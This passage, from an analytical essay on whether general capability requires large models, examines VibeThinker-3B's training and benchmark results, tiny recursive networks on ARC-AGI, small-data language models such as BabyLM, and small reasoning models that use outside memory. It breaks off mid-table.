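The team first collected solutions from stronger models. They took maths problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with working tests, and rewrote them to create many more. Strong teacher models, which the team doesn't name, solved each new problem several times, and the team used the most common answer as the reference answer. They kept several different solutions to each problem, with all the intermediate reasoning, and used automatic filters to remove wrong solutions, badly worded problems and anything that shared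 runs of words with the test questions.

The student model trained on this material five times. It then trained twice more on a harder subset, consisting of problems whose solutions were at least 5,000 tokens long and which an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts. The team saved copies during training and, for each subject, chose the copy that found the most valid solutions over repeated attempts. They then merged the parameters of these copies into one model.

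Next came reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. A program compared the student's maths answers with the official ones and ran its code against tests. A problem that the student always solves has little left to teach it, and one that it never solves gives it no success to learn from. So the team gave each problem a weight that depended on p, the share of attempts that succeeded:

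weight = exp(−γ × D(p))

D(p) measures how far p is from one half, and γ is a positive constant. Problems that the student solved half the time therefore counted most.

A later round of maths training favoured shorter solutions. If the only two correct solutions to a problem took 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, for example, their rewards changed from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong answers still earned nothing, however short they were.

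The team trained the student on maths, then code, then science. Training on one subject can damage skills in another, so they saved a version after each stage, collected correct solutions from all three versions and trained a single model on them. This is self-distillation, because the teachers are earlier versions of the student. The team favoured solutions that the student still gave a fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those. A last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions on things like format and length.

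Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, notes that the developers didn't run controlled tests of every stage or disclose the total computing cost. The results show that the whole recipe works, but not how much each part contributed.

### Scores beside much larger models

The table gives some results from Xu and colleagues' report. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench test competitive programming, and GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA.

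| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
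| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

The AIME result is the most striking but not the most informative. Every model in the report with at least 20 billion parameters and an AIME 2026 score got between 89.8 and 95.8, a range of less than two questions. Because the test barely separates a 20-billion-parameter model from a 744-billion-parameter one, it can't show that VibeThinker equals the best of these models.

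IMO-AnswerBench is a better test because it is longer and harder. VibeThinker solved about eight fewer problems than DeepSeek V3.2 and 27 fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. It easily beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 200 times as many parameters and scored 60.8. This progress is remarkable, although most of the models VibeThinker matched were several months old and developers have since released much stronger ones.

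The gaps are clear on the other two tests. On GPQA-Diamond, VibeThinker made nearly four times as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro. On OJBench, where every model did worse than on LiveCodeBench, it trailed Gemini by 20 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 10.

VibeThinker's highest maths scores took much more inference compute. In a method that Xu and colleagues call claim-level reliability assessment, the model writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five important claims from each and checks them itself. Each solution's weight is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one failed claim gets a weight of 0.33 and one with two gets 0.08. The method selects the answer with the greatest total weight. This raised the AIME 2026 score to 97.1 and the IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6, but the GPQA-Diamond score only to 72.9.

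By the earlier formula, generating 32 solutions takes 32 × 6 billion = 192 billion operations per token of solution length, before any checking. Kimi K2, which is the same size as K2.5, performs about 64 billion operations per token. So if the solutions are equally long, the small model with this method does three times as much arithmetic as the trillion-parameter one. But the small model needs only 6 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, so the result is much stronger evidence against a minimum number of parameters than against a minimum amount of inference compute.

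### Contamination and fair comparison

A model may do well on a published test because the questions were in its training data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that some models can complete half the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, yet fail on tests released after their training. It also warns that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, such as the one VibeThinker is built on.

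Alibaba released the base model in 2024, so only the later training could have included AIME 2026, which took place months before VibeThinker's release. Xu and colleagues filtered out text that overlapped with the tests, but such filters can miss reworded problems. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models overfitted to one year's AIME tend to do worse on the next. VibeThinker did slightly better on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2025, where it scored 91.4.

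The best evidence against contamination comes from LeetCode, a website that holds regular programming contests. Xu and colleagues used eight contests from 25 April to 31 May 2026. Each had four problems, making 32 in all, and the model tried each problem four times. It passed on 123 of the 128 submissions. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* says that the contests took place after training had finished, although it wrongly describes the 128 submissions as separate problems. Four of the five failures came in one contest, so those four may all have been on the same problem.

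GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128, GPT-5.2 passed 122 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111. But METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, while VibeThinker's developers advise against using their model as an autonomous coding agent. A test that ranks VibeThinker above Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures something much narrower than the ability to do a programmer's job.

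The other models' scores came mostly from their developers' reports and public leaderboards rather than from a shared test, so the comparison could favour either side. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) independently measured one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-Think, at 70.0 to 72.1 on AIME 2026, depending on the seed. Xu and colleagues list 69.1, which is not unfairly low. VibeThinker leads it by more than 20 points, too much to be due to luck.

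### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They think reasoning with checkable answers relies on a few reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, keeping track of constraints and correcting mistakes, and that training can compress these into a small "reasoning core". They think broad knowledge and general-purpose ability take many parameters because they depend on covering a huge number of separate facts, concepts and rare situations.

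The part of the hypothesis about knowledge fits the measurements of factual storage described earlier. The hypothesis also has some support outside maths and programming. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) compared models on 17 sets of geography questions. With written reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B trailed the largest models by about 24% on knowledge, but only 13% on reasoning and 18% on applying knowledge. It beat GPT-OSS-120B on five of the ten sets that tested reasoning or application. This last comparison favours the small model, because the researchers gave the GPT-OSS models only a small allowance for reasoning.

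VibeThinker's own scores fit the hypothesis less well. A program can check answers on both OJBench and LiveCodeBench, so if all such reasoning fitted equally well into a small core, VibeThinker shouldn't have fallen so far behind on OJBench. The harder problems may require more specialised algorithms, which are partly a matter of knowledge, or they may require longer or more reliable reasoning, which size also helps with. The hypothesis doesn't distinguish knowledge from reasoning sharply enough to settle this.

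GPQA-Diamond is also an imperfect measure of how much knowledge fits into a small model. Qwen3.5-4B beat VibeThinker on it by six points with only a third more parameters, so part of VibeThinker's gap to Gemini 3 Pro must come from training rather than size. A good test of the hypothesis would apply the same training recipe to models of different sizes, such as 1.5, 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. It would strongly support the hypothesis if maths scores levelled off with size while knowledge scores kept rising.

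### Contest problems and general capability

Xu and colleagues write that their results don't imply that a 3-billion-parameter model has matched the leading systems in "comprehensive capabilities". The copy of the model card published as TerraBytes' *VibeThinker 3B* also warns that they didn't train the model to use tools or work as an agent, and recommends larger models for broad knowledge.

Anecdotal reports from users fit this description. In *It's a very strong model for what it is trained! Bravo!*, the user codingquark-personal praised its answers to the kind of hard programming problems it was intended for. On the discussion page of WeiboAI, the developers' account, another user complained that the model's linear algebra code was a disaster compared with Qwen3.5-4B's. The developers replied that the release wasn't aimed at tool use or at turning research papers into code.

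A maths contest problem is unambiguous, needs no outside information, and has one right answer that a program can check. Most jobs, by contrast, involve unclear goals, missing information and tasks that go on for days. VibeThinker also works only with text. It is well short of general capability as defined at the start.

VibeThinker's developers trained it for contests and didn't try to make it general, so its failures on other tasks are weak evidence about what 3 billion parameters can hold. Comparisons between models of different sizes from the same family are more useful, because their training is at least similar.

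### Long tasks

A task with many steps can defeat a model that finds each step easy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how quickly small errors add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

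At 99% accuracy, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, lets the model run for about ten times as many steps. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that long answers must fail, but it also explains why a slightly more reliable model can be far more useful.

To measure this, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning.

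All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and the larger models stayed accurate for significantly more turns. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the chance of a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on.

One reason was the models' own mistakes. Planting wrong totals earlier in the conversation led the models to make more errors later, and greater size did not fix this. Qwen3 models with written reasoning turned on didn't have the problem. Written reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add the numbers for more than six words without it, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it.

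Size helps with long execution, but reasoning and training matter at least as much. Even with reasoning turned on, the larger models in each family kept executing correctly for longer, although the researchers caution that training on the task itself might change their results. VibeThinker's long solutions show that a small model can stay on track for thousands of tokens when its developers train it to.

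### The R1 students on longer problems

DeepSeek's distilled models allow a better-controlled comparison, because they were all distilled from the same larger model. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and had them write out their reasoning. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string had an even number of 1s, and find the item at a given position in a list. Each task came in 12 lengths, from 2 items to 500, with 100 problems at each length.

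The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer:

P(n) = P∞ + (P₀ − P∞) × exp(−n / ν)

Here n is the number of items, P₀ is the chance of success on the shortest possible problem, and P∞ is the chance on very long ones. A larger ν means the model can handle longer problems. For addition, ν rose from about 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. If the success rate started at 100% and fell towards zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time, and the largest 76%.

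For addition, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling ν took about 2.7 times as many parameters. The other tasks also showed diminishing returns. This is good evidence that size matters even for simple reasoning, at least with this training recipe.

These results are also evidence against a sharp threshold, because ability rose gradually over a 47-fold range of sizes. Larger models didn't use systematically fewer tokens for their correct answers, so a small model uses far less arithmetic on the problems it can solve. But DeepSeek built the students from several different base models, including a Llama model at the largest size, so not every difference between them comes from the number of parameters.

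### Reasoning under constraints

Problems can also be hard because many conditions have to hold at once. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, on maths, physics, chemistry and programming. Each model tried every question ten times. Qwen3-32B averaged 65.8% and Qwen3-8B 59.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 66.9% and GPT-OSS-20B 59.5%.

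To find out what the larger models did better, Lin and Huang selected questions that the larger model got right at least 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one, 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a correct solution from the larger model and an incorrect one from the smaller, and asked it to explain the difference. They then grouped nearly 4,000 of these explanations by meaning. In one common pattern, the larger models turned a problem's conditions into precise constraints and used them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller models more often relied on trial and error.

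This is a plausible description of good reasoning, but weak evidence that only large models can do it. The researchers kept only questions on which the larger model had a big advantage, and told Gemini which solution was correct. If they had done the same with questions on which the smaller model did better, they might have found similar strengths in its answers. The overall gaps between the models are more reliable evidence, and they are modest. Quadrupling the number of parameters raised Qwen3's score by 6.4 points, much less than the difference that training makes between VibeThinker and Qwen3.5-4B on olympiad problems.

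### Agent tasks

An agent has to choose a series of actions, and each result affects what it should do next. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using three simple text games. In the first, the model removes items from a list until the list matches a target, but can only work from left to right. In the second, it searches a branching tree for a particular value, and in the third, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The models could write brief reasoning but could not use their long "thinking" mode.

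The larger models did better in every game. As in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the models failed mostly because they were inconsistent. A model could choose an optimal move more than 60% of the time and still almost never finish a long game successfully. In the list game, one wrong removal loses the game.

The researchers also gave the models help, including a perfect hint about the next step and an accurate summary of the current situation. Replacing the full history with a short summary helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but slightly hurt the two larger ones. Part of the small models' disadvantage therefore came from how they handled a long history, and organising that information better reduced it.

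These games are much simpler than real work with software or people, and the models had no special training for them. The results show a common disadvantage of small models, but they don't show that it is unavoidable.

### Which necessity claims survive

Unless its scores are badly contaminated, VibeThinker shows that a small transformer can compete with the large models of 2025 on olympiad-style maths. Hundreds of billions of parameters are therefore not a requirement for transformers, or for methods in general. This matters for the wider argument because difficult maths was once among the most convincing examples of something only very large models could do.

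No known transformer with fewer than 10 billion parameters is generally capable. The best current argument that none can be is that broad competence requires many skills at once, and enough reliability to use them over long tasks. But the size comparisons don't support 10 billion, or any other number, as the minimum. They show gradual improvement with size, mostly in models not trained for the tasks tested, and better training has often made up for a large difference in parameters.

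VibeThinker is also no evidence against the claim that scale is necessary for discovery, because it learned from stronger models that somebody had to train first. Whether general intelligence requires a lot of inference compute is harder to judge. Small models do less arithmetic per token, but some of their best results came from writing long solutions or trying the same problem many times. A generally capable small model might therefore still need a lot of computation for each task.

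## Very small networks and small training sets

Researchers have also trained networks far smaller than VibeThinker-3B from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, without a teacher model or general text. Two of these networks attracted wide attention in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient presented in a 2025 paper of the same name, has 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has only 7 million, about a four-hundredth as many as VibeThinker-3B. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, derived TRM by removing most of HRM's complications.

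Both networks became known through ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that Chollet designed to measure how well a system works out unfamiliar rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 and is harder.

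### How the loop works

TRM keeps track of the question x, its current answer y, and a hidden state z, a block of numbers that works like scratch paper. A single network with two layers does all the work:

1. The network reads x, y and z and produces a new z. It does this six times in a row.
2. The network reads y and z and produces a new y.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times, which completes one round.
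4. It carries y and z over to the next round, for up to 16 rounds.

One round applies the two layers 21 times, so 16 rounds amount to 672 layers of computation using only two layers' parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve its current answer. HRM works similarly but has two networks, one updated more often than the other. Sapient modelled this design on the brain's fast and slow processes.

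On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles, a 5-million-parameter TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles and HRM solved 55.0%. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while HRM scored 40.3% and 5.0%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored lower than both, at 15.8% and 1.3%, but Grok 4 scored higher, at 66.7% and 16.0%. Training TRM for ARC took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at full speed throughout, that is at most about 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the training compute in the 3-billion-parameter example.

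### Scores since then

Recursive networks have improved, but not dramatically. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained several of them in the same setup and added a new one with 13.6 million parameters. They also trained an ordinary transformer that goes through its layers only once. The ARC scores below allow two attempts.

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku | Maze |
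|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | Not stated | 33.5% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 4.2% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 2.5% | 87.4% | 80.0% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 7 million | 53.3% | 7.5% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% | 98.4% | 84.7% |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores seem fragile. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported 16.0% for its network with a single attempt, but the retrained version got 5.8%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) later simplified TRM further, to one state and one kind of update, and beat TRM's published ARC scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points.

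Tiny networks outperformed most large models on ARC only briefly, because general-purpose models have improved much faster. Chollet and colleagues report that by late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% at $31 per task with added software that had it check and revise its answers. The leading models have improved a great deal since.

### What does the work

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on non-public tasks, and it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one component at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, used in place of the paired fast and slow networks, scored within about five points of HRM. The outer loop, which feeds each answer back in for another round, mattered far more. Adding a second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight refinements doubled it. Most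 of the benefit came from looping during training. A network trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both got only one round at test time.

An ordinary transformer nearly matched HRM here but fell far behind the recursive networks on Sudoku in the later study, because ARC Prize kept the outer loop around its transformer and Shakhvalieva and colleagues removed it. Their comparison is also flawed, because on ARC-AGI-1 their recursive model does up to 48 times as much computing per pass as the control. Gao and colleagues compared networks at equal FLOP, and a looped network scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1 while an ordinary one with eight times the parameters scored 23.75%. So repetition helps even without extra compute, at least on these puzzles.

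How much recursion helps at test time depends on the puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that a published copy of TRM scored 38.25% after the first step of its recursion and 40.5% after the last. On other grid puzzles, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recurrent networks steadily corrected their mistakes over 16 steps. A Sudoku requires a long chain of deductions, while an ARC rule may take only a few operations to apply once the network has learned it.

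Roye-Azar and colleagues also measured the effect of voting. TRM normally solves 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the grid turned or the colours swapped, and submits the most common answer. It scored 40.0% with voting and 29.25% with a single pass over each original puzzle.

When HRM and TRM answer a task, they receive only the new grid and a code that identifies the task. The developers have already trained them on the task's example pairs, labeled with the same code. Roye-Azar and colleagues' most surprising result was that TRM's score fell to zero when they gave it a blank or wrong code. They suggest that the code works like a key that retrieves a small program for the task.

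The zero doesn't count heavily against TRM, because the code is the network's only link to the examples and nobody could infer the rule from the new grid alone. TRM hadn't memorized the answers either, since the test solutions weren't in its training data. Its main limitation is that it can't respond to a new task until someone trains it again with that task's examples included.

ARC Prize's results support this reading. When the researchers trained HRM only on example pairs from the 400 tasks in the test, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. It was mostly learning each task from its own few examples. CompressARC, an even smaller system with 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

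This is good evidence that learning a simple rule from about three examples doesn't always require a large network or a large corpus. But people did help HRM and TRM by supplying the altered copies, from which the networks learn that rotating a grid or swapping its colours doesn't change the underlying rule. On Chollet's measure, such built-in knowledge counts against a system.

### One network for each kind of puzzle

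A network that solves hard Sudokus may not be able to solve other puzzles, or even Sudokus of other sizes. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on 9 × 9 grids solved none of the much easier 4 × 4 ones and couldn't accept larger grids. Anyone who can do the standard puzzle can do the small one after a sentence of explanation. The design that gave TRM its best Sudoku score solved no mazes, even after training on them, so Jolicoeur-Martineau used a different design for mazes.

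Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one network with 27.3 million parameters on four kinds of puzzle at once. It scored 28% on arithmetic puzzles and under 0.1% on predicting Conway's Game of Life. It never solved a Sudoku or a maze, though it got 87.5% of the individual symbols in the mazes right. This doesn't establish that a network must be larger to learn several kinds of puzzle, because the run stopped after 300 of its planned 2,000 passes through the data, and the researchers say they can't rule out a poor training schedule or an unbalanced mix of puzzles.

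Training a separate network for each skill would not solve the problem. Ten thousand networks of 7 million parameters each would have 70 billion parameters in total. A single network that shared what the skills have in common could be much smaller, but nobody has built one. With separate networks, someone would also have to identify every skill in advance and prepare training puzzles for it, whereas a generally capable system has to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest using small networks as tools that a language model can call on for narrow problems.

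The same study also tested small networks on arithmetic puzzles, in which the network is given numbers and a result and has to fill in the missing operations. The researchers trained it on results up to 101 and tested it on results from 102 to 201. Networks of the same size solved between 8% and 71% of the puzzles with larger results, depending only on how far back through the loop the training signal reached. Doubling the number of layers did not consistently improve accuracy. If a developer had tried only the worst of these settings, the network would have seemed too small for the task.

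### TinyStories and BabyLM

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research created TinyStories, a collection of short stories that uses only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with under 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of fluent and mostly consistent fiction. Models ten times that size, trained on ordinary text, often became incoherent within a few words. Much of the size that fluent writing seemed to require was needed to cover the variety of language in ordinary text. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the small models still depended on much larger ones.

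BabyLM, an annual competition, limits the amount of training text rather than its difficulty. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the main limits for 2026 at 10 million and 100 million words. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Models may make about ten passes over the text.

The table gives recent scores on three of the tests. The 10-million-word column covers ten leading entries as of 8 September 2026, listed in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who were competing themselves. The four models in the 100-million-word column are those compared in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) and aren't necessarily the best of their class.

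| Test | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 50% | 67–73% | 74–78% |
| Tracking what is where after objects move | 20% | 17–29% | 16–22% |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 37.5% | 36–41% | 35–40% |

Language models trained on little text learn a fair amount of grammar and almost nothing about the physical world. Ten times the text seems to improve their grammar but not their knowledge of the world. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the previous year's competition, trained on 100 million words, matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test. All of them still fell short of people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks.

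The models' inability to learn reliably from examples in the prompt matters more for general capability. The organisers wanted to test models with such examples, but found that 100 million words of training text were too few. They cite research in which the internal machinery for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A system that can't pick up a task from examples is far from able to learn most of what people can. Standard transformers may need that much text, but not every possible method does, because children manage with less.

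### Written steps in a million parameters

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) tested whether written reasoning also helps a network with about a million parameters, too few for ordinary language. The network was given a string of nested brackets, such as ([]{()}), and had to produce the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. A program wrote worked solutions for the training examples, removing a few irrelevant brackets at each step until only the answer was left.

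When the researchers left a middle range of nesting depths out of training, models that gave only the answer were right 80.5% of the time on those depths, while models that wrote out the steps were right 98.0% of the time. Replacing the steps with meaningless dots cut accuracy to 4.3%, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra tokens.

The improvement was much less reliable outside the range of the training examples. Written steps raised accuracy from 50.9% to 66.7% on deeper nesting than any in training, but lowered it from 39.6% to 21.6% on shallower nesting, where the solutions take more steps than those in training. Small networks can therefore work step by step, but here people supplied the procedure and the models only partly learned it.

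### A large network with little data

Most of these experiments use a small network and a small training set together, so they can't show which of the two limits the system's performance. The organisers' main 2025 baseline for training on 100 million words had around 120 million parameters. We can't infer from its weaknesses what a network a thousand times larger would learn from the same text.

Results on puzzles suggest that extra size can hurt performance. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM four layers instead of two and cut the repetitions to keep the amount of computation about equal, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. The larger network probably overfit, memorizing its thousand training puzzles instead of learning how to solve them. Gwern's proposal, described earlier, rests on the opposite assumption, that a network needs enormous spare capacity to find general rules in a small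 amount of varied text.

The scaling law offers limited guidance here because it has no term for overfitting and doesn't cover repeated passes through the same text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, having just 120 million parameters adds about 0.7 to the loss, while having just 100 million words of training text adds more than 2. Making the network enormous would remove only the first penalty.

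A direct test would be feasible. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that BabyLM limits words and passes but not FLOP. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 100 million words for ten passes would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 2% of the training compute in the 3-billion-parameter example. If the model could then learn new tasks from a few examples, and a small network trained on the same text could not, size would be part of what is needed to learn from little data. If it merely memorized the text, children's efficiency would more likely come from how they learn, or from what they get besides words.

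## A small reasoning model with outside memory

A small model can't store as many obscure facts as a large one, but it could look them up. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, described a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that trades encyclopaedic knowledge for capability. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates his post to 27 June and reports that he wanted such a model to run constantly on every personal computer. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay published a few weeks earlier, had independently predicted models that know less, reason better and rely on tools for the rest. A generally capable model of this kind would refute the claim that running a general intelligence takes a large network.

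### Karpathy's reasons

Karpathy explained the idea more fully later that year in Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks pretraining does two separate things. It fills a network with facts, and it builds general procedures for learning from examples and solving problems. He would like to keep the procedures and remove most of the facts.

One of his reasons is that the facts take up room in the model. He says that a random page from a pretraining dataset is "total garbage", and that developers need very large models to compress so much of it. He also suspects that today's agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet partly because they rely too much on what they remember. People, by contrast, are bad at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns.

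Karpathy guessed that "in 20 years" a model with a billion parameters could hold a very productive conversation. It might have to look up facts, but it could detect when it needed to. Patel thought a billion was too many, since models had shrunk about a hundredfold in two years while improving. Karpathy offered no calculation, but his intuition was that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He would also leave a basic curriculum of knowledge in the model, because it couldn't reason internally if it had to look up everything.

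The argument for a cognitive core depends on four premises:

1. Facts take up much of a large model's size.
2. A system can fetch those facts when it needs them.
3. Skill at solving problems survives without them.
4. The core can tell what it needs to look up.

### Retrieved text

The simplest kind of outside memory leaves the model unchanged. Developers split a collection of documents into passages. A separate network converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and puts them in the prompt.

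RETRO, a 2022 design from DeepMind, builds retrieval into the network. It finds chunks of text similar to the input and feeds them in through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on material outside its main input (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Co-LMLM*). Storing raw text for retrieval this way takes up a lot of space (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*).

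Pouransari and colleagues at Apple also tested ordinary retrieval on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Passages from Wikipedia raised its average score on knowledge-heavy tests from 46.9% to 49.2%, but reading them increased the computation by 70%. Passages from a 70-terabyte collection of web text lowered the score slightly, so the quality of the collection matters more than its size. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers expect a better retrieval system to help more with models that have been.

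Adding passages to the prompt doesn't free any parameters, because the model already uses them to store facts. To free them, developers have to change how the model is trained.

### Keeping facts out of the parameters

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried this at Cornell University:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. From a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, it might extract "Napoleon, birth date" and the answer, 15 August 1769.
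2. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked a 3-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
3. During training, the new network saw each answer in the text, but the loss ignored those tokens. The network therefore gained nothing by memorizing the answer, though it still had to learn when to request one.
4. When the finished model writes a request, a program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts the answer. The model then continues writing.

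In Feldman and colleagues' later version, the model produces a special token instead of writing out a request, and the system uses the network's internal state at that point as the search query. This saves time and lets the query reflect everything the model has read so far. Their store had 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion when they added other web text.

Their 360-million-parameter model scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. That is about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the benchmark is meant to test what models know without looking anything up. When the researchers switched off the store, the score fell to 0.5%, so the facts were outside the network.

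### Memories made of parameters

An outside memory can also consist of parameters that the network loads only when they are relevant. Pouransari and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion documents into four levels of topics, starting with 16 broad ones and dividing each topic into 16 narrower ones at the next level. They gave topics their own blocks of parameters, each trained mostly on documents about its topic. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest topic at each level, loads the matching blocks and adds them to a small network that is always in use.

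Outside memory helps most with rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the chemical elements mentioned least in its training text. With memory blocks about a tenth of its size, it was correct for 83%.

DeepSeek-AI's version, called Engram, works on short phrases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it processes each token:

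1. It takes the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Princess of Wales".
2. A fixed formula converts them into addresses in a very large table.
3. The network fetches the numbers stored at those addresses.
4. It compares them with its current representation of the text, and gives them little weight if they don't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with the same total size, computation per token and training text. One had 72 selectable experts in each layer, while the other had 55 and used the saved parameters for an Engram table. The table below shows this result and three comparisons with larger models. All scores are percentages, with the memory system's score first.

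| Memory system | Compared with | Factual tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
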